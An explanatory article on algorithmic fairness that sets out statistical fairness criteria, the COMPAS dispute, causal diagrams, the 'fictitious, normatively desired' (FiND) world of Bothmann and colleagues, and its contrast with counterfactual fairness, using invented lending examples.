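# Fair worlds in algorithmic fairness: judging decisions by an imagined world where protected attributes have no effect

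## Predictions about people, protected attributes and causal diagrams

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research in computer science, statistics, law and philosophy on whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat people fairly. Banks use such predictions to decide on loans, and courts use them to set bail. Some researchers hold that a decision is fair if it treats people according to the position they would have in an imagined world where race, sex and similar characteristics did not affect their prospects. The best-developed version is the "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, proposed by Bothmann, Peters and Bischl in *What Is Fairness?* (2022). Their proposal responds to a dispute about statistics and uses a particular way of diagramming cause and effect, and it is hard to follow without some familiarity with both.

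### From data to decision

A lender starts with records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and ages, and of whether each borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect these features with the target, the outcome the lender wants to predict, which here is repayment. The resulting model estimates each new applicant's chance of repaying as a number between 0 and 1. Developers build court risk tools in much the same way. The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained* describes how they fit the weights on factors such as age and prior arrests to past cases with known outcomes, often whether the person was arrested again within two years. Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) survey the use of such tools in criminal justice and their potential for bias.

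Strictly speaking, the estimate describes a type of applicant. Everyone with the same recorded features receives the same estimate, however much they differ in ways the lender didn't record. Bothmann and colleagues count this coarseness as a source of unfairness even when race and sex play no part.

To turn a predicted chance of repayment into a decision, the lender needs a cut-off, which depends on the cost of mistakes. If a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 90%. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows more generally that the best rule for minimising expected cost is a threshold on the predicted chance, and that different costs move the threshold. A court does something similar when it treats defendants above a certain score as high risk, though the harm of a needless month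 in jail is harder to quantify than the loss on a bad loan. Bothmann and colleagues separate the prediction from the decision. In their view, a model can be accurate or inaccurate, but only the treatment that follows from it can be fair or unfair.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that law or morality forbids using to differentiate between people. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 3 of the German constitution all list protected attributes. The obvious way to comply is to delete the attribute from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires this of credit-scoring models in the United States.

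Deleting a protected attribute from the data leaves information about it behind, because other variables are correlated with it. Visits to a single website may be only slightly more common among women than among men, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such weak signals, which together predict a person's sex fairly accurately. *Classification* calls these signals redundant encodings. If sex helps to predict the target, a model trained without the sex column will tend to reconstruct it from the other variables.

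The Stanford chapter demonstrates the point with 5,000 simulated people. One model uses group membership, a person's true ability to repay, and a stand-in for ability that also varies with group, like a postcode in a segregated city. Its average predictions for the two groups differ by 10.5 percentage points. A second model uses only the stand-in, and the gap grows to 14.7 points. This model omits true ability as well as group membership, so the chapter is too quick to attribute the larger gap to the missing group column. If the model had kept true ability, removing group membership would have narrowed the gap without closing it, because the stand-in would still have carried some information about group membership. Unawareness therefore does not guarantee equal treatment.

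### Three statistical criteria and a conflict

If we can't tell from a model's inputs whether it treats groups alike, we can look at its outputs instead. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for doing this, most of them related to the following three.

Demographic parity requires a given prediction or decision to occur at the same rate in every group. For example, a bank would approve the same share of men and women, or a court would label the same share of black and white defendants high risk. The criterion doesn't depend on people's actual outcomes, so a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully among male applicants and at random among female applicants, as long as it hired the same share of each.

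The equal error rates criterion, also called equalized odds or error rate balance, takes the actual outcome into account. Among defendants who are not rearrested, the tool must wrongly flag the same share of each group (the false positive rate). Among those who are rearrested, it must miss the same share of each group (the false negative rate, or miss rate). The idea is that no group should bear more than its share of the tool's mistakes.

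Predictive parity requires that, among the people the tool flags as high risk, the same share in each group go on to have a new arrest. This share is the tool's precision. If it is equal across groups, a flagged person's average chance of a new arrest is the same in every group.

Each demand sounds reasonable, but in most real situations a tool cannot meet them together. In an invented example, there are two groups of 1,000 defendants each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are arrested again within two years; these shares are the base rates. The tool has 80% precision and a 20% miss rate in both groups.

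| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a new arrest | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged as high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Defendants without a new arrest | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged as high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as likely to carry a false flag as the same sort of person in group B. No carelessness in the design produced this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities hang together in one equation:

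false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

That comes to 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Once precision and miss rate are fixed, the base rate alone determines the false positive rate. *Fairness Metrics* (2020), which compares the criteria, therefore warns practitioners to treat the difference in false positives as a consequence of equalising the other two. The designers could raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, but they would then flag 160 people wrongly alongside the 160 they flag rightly. A flag would then be correct half the time in group B, compared with four times out of five in group A.

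This impossibility theorem, which follows from Chouldechova's equation, has two exceptions. Either the groups have equal base rates, or the tool never raises a false alarm. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no labels. They require that a score of 70% correspond to 70% actual cases within each group, and that people with the same eventual outcome receive the same average score whichever group they belong to. A tool can meet both requirements only if base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Even meeting both approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem also applies when people, rather than software, assign the risks.

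Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria. In the invented case, the tool violates it by flagging 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The survey *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), by Mitchell and colleagues, collects proofs that demographic parity is compatible with predictive parity only if base rates are equal, and with equal error rates only if base rates are equal or the prediction is useless. Base rates are equal by construction in the FiND world, which is why some of its defenders think the conflict disappears there.

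The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a risk tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives false positive rates of 45% for black and 23% for white defendants, and miss rates of 28% and 48%. Northpointe answered that its scores were about equally predictive for both groups, and on ProPublica's own figures precision was 63% and 59%. A rejoinder in a journal of the US courts, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, dismissed the charge of bias as the product of faulty statistics. Both sides had calculated correctly. Base rates in the data were 51% and 39%, so Chouldechova's equation made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable for any tool with equal precision.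 Four groups of scholars reached that conclusion independently, as ProPublica reported in *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*. COMPAS did not use race as an input, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes in its account of how the dispute started the field.

### Causal diagrams

Anyone with a table of groups, predictions and outcomes can check all three criteria. The table does not show why the groups' outcomes differ, and for that researchers draw causal diagrams. A causal diagram is a drawing in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others, without loops. For a small lending case, let there be four variables, sex, age, income and repayment, and five arrows:

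- sex → income
- sex → repayment
- age → income
- age → repayment
- income → repayment

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) uses a slightly larger diagram of the same kind, with debt and the loan amount in place of income.

The arrows say that an influence exists and leave open how large it is. Structural equations fill that in: each variable with arrows running into it gets an equation that computes it from the variables at the other end of those arrows, plus a term for chance. With invented numbers, income in thousands of euros a year, and "woman" standing for 1 if the applicant is a woman and 0 if he is a man, the equations might be:

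income = 40 − 8 × woman + 0.5 × (age − 40) + luck

chance of repayment in % = 70 + 0.5 × (income − 40) − 2 × woman + 0.2 × (age − 40)

We can imagine that a weighted coin then determines whether the person repays. With average luck, a man of 40 earns 40,000 and has a 70% chance of repaying, while a woman of 40 earns 32,000 and has a 64% chance. Two of the six points between them are a direct effect of sex, which follows the arrow from sex to repayment. The other four are an indirect effect through income. She earns 8,000 less, and each thousand less lowers the chance of repaying by half a point. Income is a mediator, a variable through which an indirect effect runs. The diagram also shows the problem with unawareness. A lender who deletes the column for sex still sees the lower income, which carries the whole indirect effect.

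Age, by contrast, is a confounder. It influences both income and repayment, so it makes the two move together beyond any effect income has on repayment. Suppose that men who earn 50,000 are on average ten years older than men who earn 40,000. A lender comparing the two groups will find that the higher earners' repayment rate is seven points higher, with five points due to income and two to age. Raising every man's income by 10,000 and changing nothing else would therefore increase repayment by only five points.

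The lender in the first case observes a value, while the benefactor in the second sets it. Causal claims are about the effects of setting a value. The online Causal Reasoning Book defines one event as causing another if changing the first, with everything else held constant, changes the second. The gap between observing and setting can be much larger than two points. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, introduce the subject with Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in a whole population reverses in every subgroup. They conclude that statistics needs an extra vocabulary for cause and effect.

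Age does not confound the effect of sex in this example, because no arrow runs into sex and the men and women in the model have the same spread of ages. The six-point difference that a lender would observe between men and women is therefore also the effect of sex. This conclusion depends on the diagram's assumptions, which somebody has to defend. Setting a person's sex is also a much odder operation than setting an income.

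Even so, the diagram distinguishes causal paths that the three statistical criteria cannot. The same six-point gap could arise if sex worked only through income or only directly, and a table of groups, predictions and outcomes would look the same in both cases. A lender might well think the two cases call for different treatment. The arrow from sex to income is also ambiguous. It could represent employers underpaying women, women working shorter hours, or some mixture, and people who agree on the size of the effect may still disagree about whether a bank should count that effect against an applicant.

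The old maxim "treat like cases alike" is not much help by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. One side considered defendants alike if they went on to behave alike, while the other considered them alike if they had the same score. Bothmann and colleagues explain that people have endlessly many qualities and are never exactly equal, so someone must first specify which differences matter for the decision. For example, if a woman earning 32,000 and a man earning 40,000 ask for the same loan, someone must decide whether the bank may count the whole difference in income or only the part that does not come from her being a woman.

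## The fair world defined: equals treated as equals

Whether a bank may count all of an income difference against a woman is a new version of an old question. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that a just distribution gives equal shares to equals and unequal shares to unequals. The ratio between two people's shares should match the ratio between the people themselves. A partner who invests twice as much in a business as another should therefore receive twice as much of the profit.

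Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit of some kind, but that people disagree about which qualities should count. Democrats, he said, have free birth in mind, oligarchs wealth, and aristocrats excellence. His *Politics* gives an example closer to a modern bank's problem. The best flutes should go to the best players, not the best-born, because good birth doesn't make anyone play better.

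Bothmann and colleagues start from Aristotle's rule. They call the quantity a decision should depend on "task-specific merit" ("worthiness" in earlier drafts of their paper). In deciding who gets a flute, it would be skill at playing, and in deciding who gets a loan, it is the chance of repayment. Merit in this sense is not praise for a person's character, so an admirable person with unsteady work may have little merit as a borrower and a great deal as a flautist.

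The rule can then be written as t = s(m), where m is a person's merit for the task, t is the treatment the person receives, and s is the treatment function, which turns merit into treatment. A lender's function might be a cut-off, such as lending if the chance of repayment is at least 70%, or a sliding scale, such as lending 1,000 euros for every percentage point above 50.

A function always returns the same output for the same input, so a lender who follows any formula of this kind treats equals equally. But the formula doesn't guarantee the other half of Aristotle's rule, that unequals be treated unequally. Under the cut-off, an applicant with a 71% chance and one with a 99% chance get the same loan, while the sliding scale would treat them differently. The formula works with either function, so whoever chooses s decides whether unequal merits must lead to unequal treatment, and how unequal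 it should be.

That choice cannot be derived from data, and Bothmann and colleagues leave three such questions to society: what counts as merit for the task, how treatment should depend on it, and whether to disregard the influence of any protected attributes on merit. A court deciding on bail faces the first question when it chooses between judging a defendant by the chance of appearing for trial and by the chance of avoiding a new arrest. The same person may do well on one and badly on the other. German criminal courts have an unusual answer to the second question. They set fines as a number of daily rates, and the size of each rate depends on the offender's income, so two people guilty of the same theft can owe very different sums while receiving what German law regards as the same punishment.

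*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper on measuring advantage, defines a person's merit as their probability of the target in the real world if there are no protected attributes. If there are, merit is the counterpart of that probability in the FiND world.

### Real merit and merit in the FiND world

A lending example with invented numbers has three variables: sex, income and repayment. Income is in thousands of euros a year, and "man" is 1 if the applicant is a man and 0 if the applicant is a woman.

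income = 40 + 10 × man + U

chance of repayment in % = 20 + income + 5 × man

U, the personal part, stands for everything that affects a person's income but is not influenced by sex, which could include talent, family money and luck. It can be negative, and it has the same spread among women as among men. A woman with U = 0 earns 40,000 and has a 60% chance of repaying. A man with U = 0 earns 50,000 and has a 75% chance. Sex accounts for 5 points of this 15-point gap directly and 10 through its effect on income.

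Bothmann and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a lender could treat such applicants unfairly. Treatment is descriptively unfair if people with the same real merit are treated differently. Suppose the bank's records contain few women, and its model estimates that the woman with U = 0 has a 50% chance of repaying, when her real chance is 60%. A man with U = −15 earns 35,000 and also has a 60% chance, which the model estimates correctly. On the sliding scale he can borrow 10,000 euros and she can borrow nothing, although they are equally likely to repay. Errors like this can affect anyone, so treatment can be descriptively unfair even when there is no protected attribute.

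Treatment is normatively unfair if people are treated differently because their real merits differ, but that difference in merit comes from an attribute that society has decided to protect. If the bank correctly puts the woman with U = 0 at 60% and the man with U = 0 at 75%, and its cut-off is 70%, it refuses her and lends to him. If sex is a protected attribute, the bank has given unequal treatment to two people who should count as equals.

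Bothmann and colleagues introduce the FiND (fictitious and normatively desired) world to define who should count as equals. In this imagined world, the protected attributes have no direct or indirect causal effect on the target. It is normatively desired because it expresses a society's decision that certain attributes should make no difference. *Privilege Scores* includes the words "on the target" in its definition, but in the abstract of the version published in 2025, Bothmann and colleagues write only that protected attributes "have no causal effects". The narrower wording is better because it allows sex to influence people's height in the FiND world, as long as height has no bearing on whether they repay.

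Y is 1 if a person repays in the real world and 0 if not, and Y<sub>F</sub> is the same variable in the FiND world. The probability of repayment is π = P(Y = 1) in the real world and ψ = P(Y<sub>F</sub> = 1) in the FiND world. When an attribute is protected, the lender replaces s(π) with s(ψ). The cut-off or sliding scale s can stay the same, because only its input changes.

The example also requires choosing a baseline, the group whose circumstances everyone is given. With men as the baseline, everyone in the FiND world has an income of 50 + U and a chance of repayment of 75 + U. Four applicants then compare as follows.

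| Applicant | Personal part U | Income | Real chance π | FiND chance ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, a woman | 0 | 40 | 60% | 75% |
| Jonas, a man | 0 | 50 | 75% | 75% |
| Ruth, a woman | 10 | 50 | 70% | 85% |
| Emil, a man | −10 | 40 | 65% | 65% |

With a cut-off of 70%, the bank lends to Jonas and Ruth if it uses real chances. If it uses FiND chances, it also lends to Clara, who moves from last place to a tie with Jonas. Emil gets no loan in either case.

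*Privilege Scores* measures the gap between the two worlds with the privilege score, π − ψ. Clara's is −15 percentage points and Jonas's is 0. Amina, a fictional mortgage applicant in the paper, has a score of −67 points, because the bank's model gives her a 30% chance of repaying, compared with 97% in a world without gender discrimination. The sign and size of a score depend on the baseline. If women were the baseline, Clara's score would be 0 and Jonas's would be +15, so the same inequality would appear as his advantage instead of her disadvantage.

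The FiND world still contains inequality. Ruth is 10 points ahead of Clara in it, as in the real world. If Ruth earns more because her parents paid for a better school, and parental wealth is not on the list of protected attributes, she keeps that advantage. Someone who thinks family money is as arbitrary as sex would need to have it added to the list.

### Neutrality and preference

A lender who uses ψ approves Clara, whose real-world chance of repaying is 60%, and refuses Emil, whose chance is 65%. To Emil, this looks like a preference for women. Bothmann and colleagues distinguish preference from neutrality. Neutrality towards an attribute means that it makes no difference to a person's merit, and so none to their treatment. They take this to be what equal treatment means once an attribute is protected. Preference means treating people with the attribute better than others of the same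 merit, perhaps to speed up social change or to make a profession more mixed. A society may want either, but a preference needs its own justification because it departs from equal treatment of equals.

In the example, every woman's FiND chance is exactly 15 points above her real chance, so a bank could get the same result by adding 15 points to every female applicant's score, without considering an imaginary world. A bonus of 15 points is neutral, while a bonus of 20 includes a preference of 5. Telling them apart requires a causal estimate of how much sex has lowered women's chances. If the estimate is 5 points too high, a bank that intends to be neutral will in fact prefer women, and nobody will be able to tell from the rule alone.

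In most real settings, a neutral correction differs more visibly from a flat bonus or a quota, because an attribute affects some people much more than others. The correction would vary from woman to woman, while a bonus or quota would help those whom sex had barely held back as much as those it had held back badly. *Privilege Scores* uses this variation and suggests that the scores could identify which individuals qualify for affirmative action. That label is awkward for a correction that is supposed to be neutral, but the two descriptions are compatible if we specify the world in which we measure merit. The same loan to Clara favours her relative to her real chance and matches her chance in the FiND world.

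### Does the argument for the FiND world hold?

The case for judging people by ψ comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Fair treatment follows task-specific merit.
2. Society stipulates what counts as merit for a task.
3. To protect an attribute is to stipulate that the differences it causes do not count.
4. Merit without those differences is merit in the FiND world.

If all four are true, fair treatment follows merit in the FiND world.

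The claim that fair treatment follows merit can accommodate apparent counterexamples. Hospitals allocate organs partly by urgency, but urgency can be the merit that matters for organs. A coin toss is a fair way to award a single scholarship when two candidates are equally good, and a treatment function can represent this by giving each candidate half a chance. This flexibility protects the premise but leaves it with little content. A bank that refuses everybody treats equals equally, so on this account it is useless but not unfair. The premise mainly limits what can count as a complaint of unfairness. Clara must be able to point to somebody who has no more merit than she has and who got more.

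Most of the content therefore has to come from the stipulation of merit, and the formula doesn't rule out bad stipulations. A society of misogynists could stipulate that being a man is itself a merit in a borrower, and its banks could then apply t = s(m) correctly. Bothmann and colleagues offer no theory of justice that would exclude this. Their structure lets people state their moral commitments separately, and they expect law and ethics to supply those commitments. It would be unreasonable to expect computer scientists to supply them, but it follows that a decision can be fair only relative to a set of stipulations.

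The stipulation can also be wrong because the data record only a proxy for what matters. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but its data show only whether police made an arrest. If officers patrol one district more heavily than another, two people who are equally likely to offend, one in each district, will have different chances of arrest. Using arrest as the target therefore makes the measure of merit inaccurate before anyone trains a model.

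The premise about protection carries the greatest weight, and it is also the easiest to doubt. People who agree that sex should be a protected attribute may have quite different things in mind:

- Lenders must not act out of hostility to women. An unprejudiced bank could then leave Clara at 60%.
- Lenders must not use sex as an input. A bank that sees only incomes would give Clara and Emil the same figure, somewhere between 60% and 65%.
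- Lenders must disregard the direct effect of sex. Clara would rise to 65%, with men as the baseline.
- Lenders must disregard everything that sex causes. Clara would rise to 75%.

The FiND world corresponds to the last of these. A defender can say that it is the only stable option. If being a woman is no reason to give Clara a worse loan, it is hard to see how it could become one by lowering her pay. A bank that counts the missing 10,000 euros against her is indirectly treating her worse for being a woman.

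The natural reply is that her salary matters whatever caused it. Monthly instalments of 500 euros are an equal burden on a salary of 40,000 euros whether the salary is low because of discrimination or idleness. Hinsch makes a related point in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* about statistical discrimination, the practice of judging individuals by features correlated with what the decision-maker wants to know. He observes that it need not rest on hostility or false beliefs, and that employers and bank managers can have a reasonable interest in features that help them estimate future performance. This explains why a bank would want to count differences that sex has caused, but it does not settle whether the bank may do so, because a protected attribute is one for which law or morality overrides some otherwise reasonable interests.

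Aristotle's example of the flutes helps show where the disagreement lies. Imagine a city that bars girls from flute lessons, so that all its best players are boys. If the flutes are for tonight's concert, they should go to the people who will play best tonight, and the unfair ban doesn't change who they are. If the flutes are for a new music school, they should arguably go to the children who would play best after the same lessons, and many of those are girls. Discounting the effects of sex makes good sense for the school, where the choice depends on what a child would have been capable of under fair conditions, but rather little for the concert, where it depends on how well people play now.

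A loan has elements of both. The bank wants its money back, which concerns present suitability, but credit is also an opportunity that shapes people's later lives. Bothmann and colleagues can rightly answer that society is free to stipulate merit in the second sense, but someone then has to show that it has done so. A statute that merely lists sex among the protected attributes does not obviously show this, so the claim that anti-discrimination law requires the FiND world matters a great deal to their case. A more moderate view would discount some effects of protected attributes and let others stand, such as those that operate through freely chosen careers.

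If we grant that the differences caused by sex do not count, we could remove them in the lending example by subtracting 15 points from every man or adding 15 to every woman. A fixed correction like this works only when effects do not interact. If an extra thousand euros raised a man's chance of repaying by more than a woman's, the size of the correction would depend on a person's income, which itself depends on sex. Imagining a complete world avoids dividing up such combined effects, because it specifies every equation at once and everyone's merit can be calculated from the result.

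The argument is compatible with more than one such world. It shows that Clara and Jonas should have the same chance, but not what that chance should be. It could be 75%, 60% or 67.5%, depending on whether the baseline is men, women or the midpoint. The choice doesn't affect the order of the applicants here, but it does affect who gets a loan. With women as the baseline, only Ruth reaches the cut-off, at exactly 70%, and Jonas loses a loan that he would get in the real world. Bothmann and colleagues accept that several FiND worlds are possible and that choosing among them is a further normative decision.

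### What it means to differ only in sex

People often say that equal treatment means a bank must treat two applicants alike if they differ only in sex. This requirement leaves open whether Clara's equal is Emil or Jonas.

Clara and Emil each have an income of 40,000 euros, and their other recorded features are also the same except for sex. Clara's real chance of repayment is 60% and Emil's is 65%, and this 5-point gap is the direct effect of sex. A bank that treats them as equals removes only this effect. Clara's income still counts against her in comparison with Jonas, because his recorded income is higher.

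Clara and Jonas have the same personal part. Their files differ only because sex has added 10,000 euros to Jonas's income. If they are equals, the whole 15-point gap must be removed. To remove indirect effects, we therefore have to compare people with the same personal part, because comparing people with the same income leaves the effect of sex on income in place.

Research on discrimination often uses the comparison between Clara and Emil. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view in the causal inference literature defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. A researcher using that definition might show loan officers identical files and vary only the applicant's perceived race. This experiment can detect an officer who marks people down for their race, but it can't detect a disadvantage already in the file, because the files are identical.

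We can't treat Clara as equal to both men, because we have to define equals either by income or by personal part. If a match on either were enough, Emil would be equal to Clara and Jonas to Ruth, because each pair has the same income, and Clara would be equal to Jonas, because they have the same personal part. Emil would then be equal to Ruth, although her personal part is 20,000 euros higher than his and she would be 20 points ahead of him in the FiND world. By adding more applicants, we could extend the chain until everyone was equal to everyone else.

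A footnote in *Privilege Scores* points towards the personal part by explaining that a person's "individual" probability takes into account all of that person's characteristics, measured and unmeasured. Taken literally, this is not quite enough, because Clara's income is one of her characteristics and it has to change to 50,000 in the FiND world. Only the part of her that sex did not influence has to stay the same, and this part is U in the equations.

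This choice disadvantages Emil. He can object that he earns as much as Clara and is more likely to repay, yet she gets the loan. The reply is that he earns as much as Clara only because he is a man. A woman with his personal part would earn 30,000 euros and have a 50% chance of repaying. Whether he should accept this reply depends on whether he accepts that loans should be based on what people would have been able to repay under fair conditions, which returns us to the flute example.

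A bank can't observe the personal part of an applicant's income directly. In the example, it can calculate that part by subtracting 40 from a woman's income and 50 from a man's, but only if it knows which applicants are women. A bank that wants to ignore everything sex has caused must therefore record sex and use it, which is the opposite of fairness through unawareness. The calculation also assumes that sex adds the same 10,000 euros to every man's income. If it adds more for some men than for others, the bank can no longer work out anyone's personal part from income and sex alone.

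### Accuracy as a condition of fairness

Bothmann and colleagues call only treatments, never models, fair or unfair, because fairness is a property of the treatment t = s(m), and a model only estimates m. A bank could use Clara's 60% to refuse her a loan, charge her more interest or offer her free financial advice, and these treatments would differ in fairness even though the number is the same.

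The distinction is useful, but it doesn't clear developers of responsibility. They decide what the target is, which records to use and sometimes how to label the result. If a court tool labels everyone above a certain score "high risk", its designers have already chosen part of the treatment function. Anyone who objects that a tool is unfair can usually restate the objection as one about the choice of merit, the accuracy of the estimate or how it is used. Restating it this way often helps, because it makes clear who should change what.

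Accuracy matters because a decision-maker never knows m and has to apply s to an estimate. Two people with equal merit then receive equal treatment only if their estimates are also equal. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that good predictive performance is necessary for fairness, not opposed to it. Many researchers had described a trade-off between the two, in which a lender gives up some accuracy to gain some fairness.

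The accuracy they have in mind is individual calibration, which means that the chance a model gives each person is that person's true chance. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which requires only that about 70% of those given a 70% chance repay. Suppose that half of the applicants with an income of 40,000 are like Clara and the other half are like Emil. A model that uses only income and gives them all a 62.5% chance is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, because 62.5% of them will repay. But its estimate for each of them is off by 2.5 points. A lender with a cut-off of 62% would approve them all, including the half whose true chance is 60%.

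No bank can verify individual calibration. Clara takes out a particular loan only once, and whether she repays it or not, the result is compatible with a chance of 60%, 65% or almost anything else. She may not even have one true chance, because the figure may move closer to 0 or 100% as we include more of her characteristics, until there is no chance left to estimate. Individual calibration is best treated as an ideal to work towards. A bank should look for further features that separate people whose chances differ, rather than settle for being right on average.

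Equal treatment also doesn't strictly require full accuracy. A model that overestimates everyone by 5 points still gives the same figure to people with the same merit, so the bank still treats equals equally, though it will approve more people than it intended. With a cut-off of 70%, an error that puts Clara at 63% instead of 60% doesn't change the decision about her. These exceptions only slightly weaken the general claim, because errors in real models are rarely uniform. They tend to be larger for kinds of people who are rare in the data, and near the cut-off a small error can change the decision.

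The correct prediction depends on which attributes are protected. If sex is not protected, the right figure for Clara is 60%, and the bank can check its model against the repayments of many similar borrowers. If sex is protected, the right figure is 75%. A model that predicts real repayments perfectly would then be off by 15 points for every woman. The bank could not detect these errors from loan records, because the records cover only real repayments, not repayments in the FiND world.

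## How it differs from swapping someone's race or sex

To check whether Clara's sex counted against her, we can imagine her as a man and ask whether the bank would have decided differently. Researchers call this test counterfactual fairness. It seems easier to apply than the FiND standard, because no bank has records of repayments in the FiND world. The two are easy to confuse, since both rely on causal diagrams and an imaginary world, but the FiND standard keeps Clara a woman and imagines a world where her sex has no effect.

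### The swapping test

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with the consequences of that change included. In symbols:

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, X stands for the person's other recorded features, Ŷ is the prediction, and U stands for background factors that no other variable in the diagram influences. Both sides of the equation are about the same person, who has features x and belongs to group a. The person stays in that group on the left side and is moved to group a′ on the right. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y and every other group a′.

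Editing the entry for sex in someone's file is not enough to carry out the swap. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, give the example of a 27-year-old man with an income of 65,000 and a 60% chance of getting a loan. Gender influences job opportunities, so his female counterpart would probably have a different income. The calculation therefore has three steps, shown here for Clara:

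1. **Abduction:** work out the background factors from the record. Clara is a woman earning 40,000 euros, so her personal part U is 0.
2. **Action:** set the protected attribute to its new value and leave the other equations alone. "Man" changes from 0 to 1.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate everything that depends on the attribute. Her income becomes 50,000, her real chance of repaying becomes 75%, and the bank applies its rule to the new file.

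The new file is identical to Jonas's, because he and Clara have the same personal part.

Suppose the bank's score uses income alone and equals income plus 22.5. Clara scores 62.5% as a woman and 72.5% as a man, so the score fails counterfactual fairness. A perfect prediction of real repayment also fails, since it gives her 60% as a woman and 75% as a man. A score of 75 + U passes because U, her personal part, is the same in both cases. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that any prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables the protected attribute doesn't influence.

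### The law school example

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict students' first-year average grades from their entrance exam scores and earlier grade-point averages. They believed that race and sex had affected all three, so they could not use any recorded score directly.

They built two models meant to pass the test. "Fair K" assumes that a student's knowledge, which is hidden, influences all the scores. It estimates that knowledge and predicts from it alone. "Fair Add" calculates how far each student's exam score and grade-point average are above or below what race and sex would predict, and uses only these differences. A bank does the same when it works out the personal part of an applicant's income.

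| Model | Information used | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | exam score, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | exam score, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | differences from what race and sex predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair models' errors are about 5% and 6% larger than the full model's, which Kusner and colleagues describe as a small sacrifice of accuracy. But they measured the errors against recorded grades, which they consider biased, so some of the lost accuracy may only be a failure to reproduce the bias.

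They then used a fitted causal model to simulate students with their original race and sex, and again with one of the two changed. The predictions of the full and unaware models shifted when race changed but hardly moved when sex changed, because the fitted model linked sex to the scores only very weakly. This test relies on the assumption that the fitted model is true. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions usually can't be proved false even with experimental data, and that a causal model should be considered provisional.

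### Changing the person or changing the world

Swapping Clara's sex makes her a man in a world where men still earn more, and the arrows from sex to income and repayment remain. In the FiND world, Clara is still a woman, but those arrows are gone. Leininger and colleagues keep the protected attribute the same in the real and FiND worlds and change only the features it would otherwise have influenced. The following table shows each applicant's chance of repaying, with men as the baseline for the FiND world.

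| Applicant | Real world | Sex swapped | FiND world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, a woman | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Jonas, a man | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Ruth, a woman | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Emil, a man | 65% | 50% | 65% |

In the last two columns, the swapped and FiND figures agree for the women, which may explain why the two ideas are easy to confuse. If women were the baseline, the figures would agree for the men instead. Swapping the sex of both Clara and Jonas reverses the 15-point gap between them, while the FiND world closes it.

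The two columns also have different uses. The bank can use the swapped figures to check whether a rule reacts to sex, but it has to get the rule from somewhere else. Nobody proposes lending to Jonas based on his 60% chance as a woman. The FiND figures are the merits on which the bank should base its decisions. Nabi and Shpitser's "fair world" is another imagined world, which removes only the effects judged wrongful.

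A decision based on FiND merit nevertheless passes the swapping test. It passes in the FiND world because sex doesn't affect anything that matters for repayment there. It also passes in the real world if the bank can correctly work out each person's personal part, U. Clara's FiND merit is 75 + U, and her U would still be 0 if she were a man, so her merit would stay at 75.

The FiND standard does not require a decision based on real merit to agree with one based on FiND merit. The two decisions differ for Clara's loan, for example. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) gives this as the main difference from counterfactual fairness, which calls a decision fair if it is the same in the real world and the imagined one. The contrast is right about what each theory compares, but it doesn't mean that a bank using FiND merit would violate counterfactual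 fairness.

### Scores that pass without measuring merit

A bank that gives everybody a score of 70% also passes the swapping test, because changing an applicant's sex doesn't change the score. A bank that scores applicants at 75 − U passes for the same reason, even though it gives Emil 85% and Ruth 65%, the reverse of their chances in the FiND world.

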